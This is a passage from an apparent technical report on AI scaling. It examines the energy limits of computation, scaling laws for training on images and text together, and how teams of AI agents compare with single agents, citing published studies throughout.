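1. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and draws 12 watts. (Others put it nearer 20, as *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* does. The choice cancels out, because f is itself a ratio to the brain's power.)
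2. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated 10 million neurons of mouse cortex in fine biological detail, which took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so it would take 2.7 GW.
3. The computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. To keep up with a real brain it would have to run about 30,000 times faster, so they multiply the power by 30,000.
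4. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. If a superintelligence is to surpass us as we surpass chimpanzees, s is 3.
5. Human achievements are collective, so G should be 8 billion. As an optimistic alternative, they also try G = 1.

The second step has an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives 225 million, but the paper gives 900 million, so its totals are four times too high.

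| Target | As printed | From the paper's own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three times one brain | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W |
| Three times 8 billion brains | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |

The larger printed figure is about 2% of the sun's entire output, so a factor of four hardly matters. Stiefel and Coggan called the result a "hard limit" in their preprint, but in the published article they call it "a significant if not insurmountable barrier" and accept that other technology could overcome it.

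### Does equal ability require simulating a brain?

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. Physics fixes the work needed to pull a cart, but no known law fixes the number of operations needed to write a program or diagnose an illness.

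Their method also gives absurd results in the other direction. If a person takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers by hand, their brain, running at 12 watts, uses 720 joules (a joule is one watt for one second). Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, uses less than a trillionth of a joule for a multiplication. By that comparison, the chip is about 10¹⁵ times as efficient as the brain. Both ratios measure how inefficiently one kind of machine imitates another, and neither is a good guide to how much energy thinking requires.

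Stiefel and Coggan would reply that arithmetic is a narrow skill, and they explicitly exclude success in limited domains. That reply is weaker than it was in 2023, because one model can now write software, prove theorems and summarise contracts. It also doesn't address their own concession that a simplified imitation of the brain might need 1,000 times less energy than a detailed simulation. They say this would not solve the problem, but it would for a single brain. The printed figure would drop to 970 GW, below the 1,200 GW of US generating capacity, and the corrected figure to about 240 GW.

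Estimating from the computation used in human learning gives a far smaller number. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put a lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which one H100 can do on 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of an AI data centre's power to such processors, so the total power needed is about 1,750 watts. That is some 90 times what a 20-watt brain uses, far less than 27 trillion times. The estimate of brain computation is very rough, but even if it were 10,000 times too low, matching one brain would take 17.5 MW, a small fraction of Colossus 2's power.

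The population premise holds up better. At 1,750 watts each, three times 8 billion brains would need 42,000 GW, or 35 times US capacity. Energy would be a serious obstacle on present chips if a superintelligence had to do the thinking of everyone alive. But most human thought goes into people's own lives, and Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that ten people don't think ten times as much as one. A more common standard is outperforming large groups of experts. Matching a million experts with the same threefold margin would take about 5 GW, the planned size of Meta's Hyperion site.

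### Energy per task in 2025 and 2026

The energy that AI systems use for real work is a better test of this argument than any estimate based on the brain. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published figures and adjusts them to include the whole server and the building's cooling. The table shows its typical values, with two measurements for comparison. A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

| Task | Energy | Basis | Time in which a 20-watt brain uses as much |
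|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | measured by Google | 43 seconds |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | mostly models | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | models | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 answer of 11,300 tokens | 7.5 Wh | measured, processors only | 22 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | token counts × assumed energy per token | 7.5 hours |

The DeepSeek figure comes from a benchmark cited by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. The researchers, all at Microsoft, also built their own model of energy use, which divides a server's power by the tokens it generates per second, multiplies by the length of the answer, and adds the data center's overhead. For AI models with more than 200 billion parameters, this gives 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query and 3.91 Wh for a long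 reasoning query, close to Bahi's values.

The lower rows are less certain. Nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's reasoning figure come from one modelling study, and they range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses 33.8 Wh, near the top of that range, for a long GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning effort. Figures for coding agents vary at least as much. *AgentStop* (2026) measured about 3 Wh per failed attempt at repairing real software with a 30-billion-parameter model on consumer hardware. That is a fiftieth of Bahi's 150 Wh, but the model was much weaker than those the commercial agents use.

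All of this is far less power than a country uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half of METR's tasks that take people 12 hours. If each attempt used 100 times Bahi's figure for a coding task, and every success took two attempts, each success would use 30 kilowatt-hours. Averaged over the 12 hours a person would take, that is 2.5 kilowatts, about what a kettle draws.

These figures leave out training. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives about 10²⁶ operations for a recent frontier training run. At the H100's peak rate, that many operations would take 7.1 × 10¹³ joules, slightly less than Stiefel and Coggan estimate for simulating one second of one human brain. Real runs use several times more energy, and companies use many times the compute of the final run on experiments. Even so, Ostrovsky estimates only 0.6 Wh per prompt to a free chatbot, including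 a share of the energy used in development.

Energy does limit how many expert-level AI systems can run at once, but that is a weak reason to think the first one can't be built. If a billion people each gave a coding agent one task a day, the average load would be 6.25 GW by Bahi's figure. At 20 tasks a day each, it would be 125 GW, slightly more than the average load of all US industry in 2025.

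### Landauer's bound and the energy of one operation

Physics does set a minimum for ordinary computing. When a circuit erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to reappear somewhere as heat. Rolf Landauer showed that the heat is at least

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

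The H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers at 700 watts, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times Landauer's bound. Rubin's advertised rate is 50 times higher, but for four-bit numbers. Assuming it draws about 2 kilowatts, each operation takes 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 14 million times the bound.

These ratios overstate the room for improvement, because a FLOP erases much more than one bit. An operation that turns two eight-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, plus a few in the intermediate steps. Davidson and colleagues round this to ten, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A switch operating at Landauer's bound would also be useless in practice, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that reliable storage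 takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. The chip's figure also includes wires, memory and control circuits as well as arithmetic.

### How much better chips can get

CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all present chips. To find its limit, Ho and colleagues add up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = N × (energy per switch + C × L × V²)

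N is the number of transistors that switch, each with one wire of length L. C is the wire's capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt) per unit of length, and V is the supply voltage. The ranges are their guesses at the best that future four-bit hardware could achieve.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
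| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest transistor count, about 300, is for a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers, and typically a tenth of those transistors switch at a time. Wire losses scale with the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut them twelvefold. In some circuits, however, leakage makes even lower voltages wasteful.

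Sampling from these ranges gives a middle estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is 41 to about 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The middle estimate could be somewhat low, because the printed range for the wires fits V, while the paper's equation uses V². It could also be too high for a complete system, because the calculation leaves out the long wires to memory.

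Davidson and colleagues take their figure of about two orders of magnitude for present chip technology from this estimate, so their figure isn't independent support for it. They add their own estimate of the distance from today's 10¹³ operations per joule to Landauer's bound, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3 million.

The equivalent number of years depends on which trend in energy efficiency is used. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the faster rate below. An older Epoch AI analysis found that efficiency doubled every three years.

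| Ceiling | Improvement left | At 40% a year | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | 207-fold from the H100 | 16 years | 23 years |
| Near Landauer's bound | 3 million-fold | 44 years | 65 years |

The period in the first row, counted from the H100's release, ends between 2038 and 2045. Rubin's efficiency suggests the later date is safer. Under the 2-kilowatt assumption, Rubin does 18 times as many operations per joule as the H100, but under the squared rule, going from 16 bits to four would alone give a 16-fold gain. Chip designers can't repeat that step because a four-bit number has little left to cut.

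Energy per task can fall much faster than chip improvements alone would allow. Global Footprint Network (2026) relays Google's report that its median Gemini prompt used 33 times less electricity in May 2025 than a year earlier. Chips improving at the current 40% a year would take about ten years to achieve the same gain. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient in ten years. At their current rate, chips would improve efficiency 29-fold in that time, so models and software would have to improve it a further 35-fold.

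Power supply will probably become a problem long before chips reach their limits. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that doubled every year, it would exceed the generating capacity of the United States in just over five years.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length. At two picofarads per centimetre and 0.7 volts, one centimetre takes about 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The wire between neighbouring transistors is about 40,000 times shorter and takes proportionally less. Smaller transistors don't reduce the energy that long wires need, because the capacitance of those wires per centimetre has stayed about the same for more than a decade.

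Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit operation uses 0.15 picojoules and that reading a single bit from DRAM uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. For an older generation of chips, Patel and Singh report 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules per 64-bit memory access, compared with a few picojoules per operation.

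A language model's users can share some of this energy use. The table applies Ho and colleagues' figures to the earlier example of a model with 70 billion four-bit parameters and 10,000 tokens of context per user.

| Energy per token | One user | 77 users at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 1.4 J | 0.02 J |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.13 J | 0.13 J |
| Arithmetic on the parameters | 0.02 J | 0.02 J |

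When requests from 77 users are grouped, the total falls about ninefold. This explains much of the disagreement among published figures. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B on a busy server, while a test that didn't group requests works out at 1.01 Wh. With grouping, most of the remaining energy goes into the KV cache.

### In-memory, optical and reversible computing

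The obvious remedy is to compute where the data are stored. Processing-in-memory does this by putting small arithmetic units in or beside the memory chips. Patel and Singh consider it the most promising near-term solution and report that systems are beginning to use it to supplement ordinary processors.

Analogue versions go further by storing each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The inputs arrive as voltages, and the current through each cell equals its conductance times the voltage. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the array does a whole layer's multiplications and additions without moving a parameter. The drawbacks are electrical noise and the energy needed to convert the currents back into digital numbers. The method suits parameters, which stay fixed, better than a KV cache, which grows with every token. Chen and colleagues list analogue accelerators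 among the directions for the next decade, but so far these accelerators have run mostly small networks.

Light can carry data over a distance with less loss than a wire. Stiefel and Coggan cite a projection of 0.3 picojoules per bit for optical links, compared with 1 to 10 for sending a bit off a chip today. They object that this improves only communication, not computation, but communication uses most of the energy. Processors that calculate with light are further off, and Patel and Singh find that neither these nor neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's neurons, are ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

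Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's bound, which applies only to erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it doesn't need to erase any. It also charges its wires gradually and recovers most of the energy afterwards. Charging them ten times more slowly loses roughly a tenth as much energy. Some losses remain because correcting an error means erasing the record of it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, counts error correction among the limits on even reversible machines. Engineers have built small test circuits, but a full processor would need a substantial redesign.

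Reversible computing would also have to compete on price. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Ten reversible chips that each cost the same and ran at a tenth of the speed would save $2,700 of that electricity but cost $270,000 more to buy.

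## Training one model on images and text together

Joining subsystems is the last of the four amplification pathways, and its tightest form is a single model that handles both images and text. The two kinds of input share parameters, training time and context, so each can help or hinder the other. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* to find out whether images need a separate network.

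### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, an encoder network turns an image into lists of numbers, which the language model then processes alongside its text tokens. Developers usually connect an existing encoder and language model with a small adapter, then continue training on pictures with text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that most models combining vision and language still work this way. Reusing existing parts takes less computation than training new ones, but each part has learned from different data and towards a different goal.

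Early fusion processes images and text together in a single network from its first layer on, without a separate image encoder. A program first cuts the image into small squares, and one simple layer turns each square into a vector like a text token's.

Shukor and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained both designs from scratch, including the separate encoders in their late-fusion models.

### What the 457 models showed

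The models had between 275 million and 3.7 billion active parameters. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The standard data mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% web documents with pictures between the paragraphs, and 10% plain text. The largest early-fusion run used at most 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in a recent frontier training run.

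The researchers measured how well each model predicted unseen text of all three kinds and fitted the usual formula:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the floor. For early fusion, α is 0.301 and β is 0.335. The formula also predicted the error of an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any used in the fit, to within about 0.6% on average.

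| Design | Best error falls with compute C as | Growth in parameters for 10× compute | Growth in tokens for 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | C^(−0.049) | 3.4× | 3.0× |
| Late fusion | C^(−0.049) | 3.5× or 4.3× | 2.9× |
| Early fusion with sparse experts | C^(−0.047) | 2.3× | 4.5× |

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11% with either early or late fusion, almost exactly the rate for GPT-3, which was trained on text alone. The late-fusion row has two values because the paper is inconsistent. The exponent in its results table works out at 4.3, while a ratio in the text implies 3.5. With either value, late fusion needs more parameters than early fusion.

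Early fusion was slightly better at small sizes, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. After further training on questions about pictures, the early-fusion model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 47.6% on average, and its late-fusion counterpart scored 46.8%. The difference is too small to matter much, but it counts against the idea that images need their own encoder.

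### Sparse expert layers

The larger improvement came from mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects which one processes each token. Shukor and colleagues used eight experts per layer and sent each token to one. With the same number of active parameters, these sparse models had clearly lower error than dense ones, especially at small sizes, but they needed more memory.

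Many experts specialized by type of input without being assigned to do so. In the first and last layers, some handled mostly image tokens and others mostly text, while experts in the middle layers handled more of a mix. A fixed rule that sent image tokens to one block and text tokens to another gave worse results than letting the router assign them.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) gives another reason why sparse layers help. In its experiments, vision needed much more data than language, while language needed more parameters. Sparse layers provide those parameters and leave enough compute to process many images.

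### What the experiment could not test

Late fusion's chief practical advantage is that it can reuse models that are already trained, but every late-fusion model in the main comparison started from scratch. To gauge roughly how much this advantage matters, the researchers took a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text and continued its training with images. A new model matched it on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but might need up to a trillion to match it on documents and plain text. The gap on captions was harder to close when the encoder had also been trained beforehand.

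All the training mixtures in the scaling study contained both images and text. The fitted laws can therefore be used to compare two ways of joining them, but not to compare a joint model with one that only reads text. The models produced only text, so the study doesn't cover image generation. The researchers also tried only one arrangement of experts.

### Why joining inputs is costly

The first problem is that different inputs compete for the same parameters. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured this in 268 training runs with text, images and audio. They used sparse models of up to 8.3 billion parameters and expressed the loss as a smaller effective model:

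effective parameters = N × e^(−c(1 − h))

Here h is the input's share of the training tokens, and c measures how much sharing the model with other inputs impairs learning of that input. The fitted value of c is 0.46 for text, 0.85 for images and 1.87 for audio. If an input makes up 10% of the training data, the model learns it as if it had only 66% of its parameters for text, 47% for images and 19% for audio. Unlike Shukor and colleagues, they found no experts that specialised by type of input, so sparse layers don't always separate the types.

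A model also learns different kinds of data at different speeds. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including speech, images, code and molecules. The average error always fell smoothly, but the error on individual kinds of data sometimes stopped falling for long stretches. In one model with 2.7 billion parameters, progress on speech stalled for about 15,000 training steps. Larger models had fewer such pauses.

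Training can also become unstable. A gradient spike, which is a sudden jump in the size of the corrections that training makes to the parameters, can ruin a run. Aghajanyan and colleagues found more spikes in larger models and in pairs of inputs that competed more strongly. Growing the model therefore reduced the pauses but made training less stable.

Finally, images take up context. In the study by Shukor and colleagues, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels became 256 tokens, a quarter of a context of about 1,000. Doubling the height and width gives four times as many tokens and 16 times as many pairs for attention to compare. Higher resolution lowered the error on captions but raised it on documents and plain text. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video takes 921,600 tokens.

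### The formula for competition and synergy

Aghajanyan and colleagues tried to predict when two inputs stop hindering each other. Their formula starts from the average error of two separate models, one per input, and adjusts it:

joint error = average of separate errors − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

C is the synergy, the most that the error can fall because the two kinds of data carry related information. The last two terms are the competition, and they shrink as the model and the combined data grow. Joint training gives a lower error than separate training once C is larger than the sum of the competition terms. When C equals that sum, one model predicts both inputs as well as two separate models of the same size.

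For speech and text, the break-even point requiring the least compute was at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. This was an extrapolation from models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate speech and text models.

That is one success for one pair of inputs, and the form of the equation partly determines the answer. C is a constant while the competition terms shrink towards zero, so any positive C guarantees that synergy exceeds competition at some size. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the use of a constant and points out that several later studies added plain text to pictures with captions, which changed both the amount of data and the share of it that was paired. Those studies can't separate the two effects.

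### Encoders and timing in 2026

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models with and without an encoder already trained on images, which Shukor and colleagues had mostly not done. They trained matching families of 11 sparse models, with up to 44 billion parameters in total and 2.4 billion active. The two designs were practically equal on text. On tasks with images, models without an encoder needed more compute at every size, and still needed about 1.6 times as much at the largest budget.

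Part of the handicap is a slow start. These experiments measured the training error only on text tokens, so image tokens improved only if the text attended to them, and at first they contained nothing useful. A trained encoder avoids this delay. Without one, the error eventually dropped sharply, and over the same period the share of attention going to image tokens in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 22% to 65%.

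The gap narrowed as compute increased. If the trend continues, models without an encoder will catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or twice that if developers train on five times the usual number of tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.5, a recent large model, took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The crossover point is an average, and it comes early for science and mathematics questions, where the pictures are mostly symbols and simple diagrams, and much later for captions, screenshots and reading printed text. The researchers kept the encoder the same size throughout, and a larger one might have stayed ahead longer.

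When to add images during training is a separate choice, although papers also call it early or late fusion. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) gave every model a trained encoder and the same 56 billion tokens, and varied only how much text the model was trained on before its first image.

| Model size | Text read before the first picture | Error on captions | Error on text |
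|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | none | 1.149 | 3.410 |
| 300 million | 75% | 1.049 | 3.534 |
| 300 million | all | 0.990 | 6.314 |
| 1 billion | none | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 1 billion | 75% | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 1 billion | all | 0.871 | 5.854 |

Waiting to add images improves captions and harms text. The rows marked "all" are an extreme case, because the model trained on no plain text in the second phase and lost much of what it had learned. In the 75% rows, which are more informative, the gain on captions from waiting fell from 0.100 to 0.063 between the smaller and the larger model, while the harm to text stayed at about 0.13. In the fitted law, the gain on captions halves each time the model size quadruples, and the harm to text doesn't shrink, so the case for adding images from the start gets stronger with size. The lower caption error also didn't consistently improve scores on questions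 about images.

### Whether skills transfer

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford held the amount of image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of language. The models became steadily better at both understanding and generating images. Training the models to understand images also made them much better at generating images, though it slightly lowered their language scores. Training them to generate images had little effect on their other abilities. The models given more language also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't show that adding language was a better use of compute than adding images.

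Khandelwal and colleagues found more interference. In their fit, images and text each reduce the value of the other's data, and images do even more harm to audio. Audio has no reliable effect on the other two. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. But when the researchers fitted image understanding and image generation separately, text helped understanding and hurt only generation.

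The two teams therefore agree that language helps a model understand images, but they disagree about image generation. Differences in design may explain the disagreement. The Meta models had separate feed-forward blocks for images and text, and by default they generated a picture by gradually removing noise. Khandelwal and colleagues' models used the same experts for images and text, and predicted image tokens one after another.

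*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) supports that explanation. In a dense model with shared parameters, training on both skills improved understanding and harmed generation. With separate parameters for each kind of input, the effects were reversed. Among finished models, *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that models built only for understanding beat combined models at that skill, while proprietary combined models beat models built only for generation. This evidence is weaker because the models also differ in size and training data.

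### Lasting constraint or shrinking cost

The case for separate modules depends on images and text continuing to interfere with each other as models grow. Liew and colleagues found that the harm to text performance stayed the same as models grew, but it came from adding images late, so their result supports combining the two sooner. The formula of Khandelwal and colleagues is better evidence for separate modules. In it, the increase in error shrinks with model size, but each type of input still loses a fixed fraction of the parameters and data. If that is right, a joint model will always need extra compute to make up for the loss.

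The penalty for training on images and text together depends on the mixture. With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the fitted numbers imply that the model learns text as if it had 4% fewer parameters and 5% less data. Offsetting that would take about 10% more compute, or two weeks of growth if effective compute rises tenfold a year. The model learns images, the scarcer input, as if it had 54% fewer parameters and 41% less data. Offsetting that would take roughly 3.7 times the compute, or about seven months of growth. These estimates extrapolate from a fit on small models and include image generation, where most of the harm from text seems to occur.

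For models that take in images and produce text, the evidence suggests that training on both together sacrifices little performance, or that the loss shrinks as compute grows. Early fusion matched late fusion when both were trained from scratch, the advantage of starting with a trained image encoder narrowed with more compute, and language data improved visual understanding. A developer who already has a good encoder and a good language model still has reason to connect them, because it has already paid to train them. The evidence on generating images is less settled, since the same joint training helped in one architecture and hurt in another. If image generation turns out to need some separation between images and text, expert layers and separate feed-forward blocks can provide it inside one network, where attention can still connect every image token with every word.

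## Teams of AI agents compared with single agents

Several complete models can also divide up a job and exchange messages, which joins them far more loosely than sharing parameters does. Each agent works on its own part, with its own tools and context, and reports what it finds. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when such a team beats one agent that uses the same kind of model, and found that it depended mostly on the task. The best teams raised the success rate by 81% on financial research, while the worst lowered it by 70% on a planning game.

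### The controlled comparison

The researchers, at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

- In an independent team, three agents work alone, and the system joins their answers end to end without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work to three agents, checks the results and gives new instructions, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents read and debate one another's work for three rounds.
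- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

The researchers ran all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. Every system had the same total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt, which the agents in a team had to share.

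However, the step limits in the paper's appendix don't look equal. A single agent could take 10 steps, a decentralised team 27, and the workers in a centralised team 45. If the teams did get more computation, their gains are less impressive and their losses are worse.

### Where teams gained and lost

The table gives average success rates in percent. The rounded figures come from the percentage changes in the paper.

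| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company research) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over many websites) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | not given |
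| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Company research is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another reads financial filings and a third looks at operations, and none needs the others' results until the end. A single agent had to search these sources one at a time and covered too few of them.

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

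Across all benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The small differences on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

### When a single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is partly because higher success rates leave less room for improvement. A rate of 35% can almost triple, but one of 90% can rise by only a ninth. Three models from outside the main experiment show the effect on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, and its best team improved on that by 7%. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash scored 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams improved on that by 39% and 41%.

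The 45% figure is less certain than the general effect. It comes from a term in a fitted equation that loses statistical significance when the researchers allow for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The term that remains significant shows only that tasks easier for one agent also tend to be easier for teams. There are also exceptions above and below 45%. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on WorkBench, where single agents already scored 63%, and centralised teams did almost a fifth worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored 34%.

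### How well the equation predicted new cases

The full equation has 20 fitted numbers and predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted it to four-fifths of their results, and it explained about 37% of the variation in the rest. A much simpler version, with only ability, tools and number of agents, explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing.

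The equation was better at ranking structures. It correctly identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a rule based on ability alone. But the equation had been fitted to other data from the same benchmarks. For GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3.0 models, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, with a score of 56%. Hybrid teams actually scored 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team scored highest each time. The paper also reports that success rates were difficult to predict for a benchmark left out of the fit. A developer with a new kind of task would learn more from a small trial than from this equation.

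### How errors spread

According to the paper, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work errors cause. They are a poor guide to how much more often a team fails. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. The other teams failed about as often as single agents. Once the equation included the other measures, the amplification factor by itself didn't help to predict success.

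The ranking still makes sense, because nothing in an independent team catches a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while a coordinator reads all the reports and can notice what is missing. Single agents left out a fact they had already established in 16–25% of cases, independent teams in 24% and centralised teams in 8%. The researchers deliberately left out voting to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so their result isn't evidence against systems that vote, like the one that solved the Tower of Hanoi in a million steps.

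Coordination also causes errors, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 2% in centralised teams, 3% in decentralised teams and 12% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

### Why the cost grows with the team

If every agent in a team of n is in contact with every other, the team has n(n−1)/2 links, which is 6 for 4 agents and 120 for 16. If one agent coordinates the rest, there are only n−1 links, which is 3 for 4 agents and 15 for 16.

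Each message takes up context, so it has to be worth reading. Suppose a job takes one agent a million tokens of work and can be split among several agents without adding any work. The team holds ten rounds of updates, and each worker writes 500 tokens per round. In a team where all the agents are in contact, everyone reads every update. In a coordinated team, the coordinator does none of the work itself, but reads all the updates and sends everyone the same 500-token summary. The table leaves out the small number of tokens used to write these messages.

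| Team | Links | Tokens read per round | Largest load on one agent | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all in contact | 6 | 6,000 | 265,000 | 1.06 million |
| 16, all in contact | 120 | 120,000 | 137,500 | 2.20 million |
| 4, one coordinating | 3 | 3,000 | 338,000 | 1.03 million |
| 16, one coordinating | 15 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 1.15 million |

When all agents communicate with each other, going from 4 agents to 16 only about halves the largest load on any one agent and doubles the total tokens. When they communicate through a coordinator, the same increase cuts the largest load by more than three-quarters and adds 12% to the total tokens. Models read faster than they write, so messages would take up a smaller share of a real team's time than of these loads. However, few jobs divide perfectly, and by Amdahl's law the undivided part limits the speed-up.

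The coordinator saves tokens by discarding information. In the larger team, it condenses 7,500 tokens of updates into 500. If each rewriting preserves a particular detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches another agent 90% of the time when sent directly and 81% of the time through a coordinator, which rewrites it a second time. Adding a layer of group leaders raises the number of rewritings to four and lowers the figure to 66%. A single agent avoids this loss as long as the whole job fits in its context.

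In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7 turns on average, decentralised and centralised teams took 26 to 28, and a hybrid team took 44. If 4,800 tokens are divided evenly over those turns, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the hybrid team has 108.

The researchers fitted a curve in which n agents take a number of turns roughly proportional to n^1.7, which predicts 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that under a fixed budget there is a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents. This conclusion is too strong, because the curve is based on averages for small teams with different structures and so can't separate the effect of size from that of structure. When they varied the size directly, up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

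*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for teams that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose. Total tokens kept growing as agents were added, so a team of eight did not minimize the tokens used for the whole job.

### What goes wrong in teams

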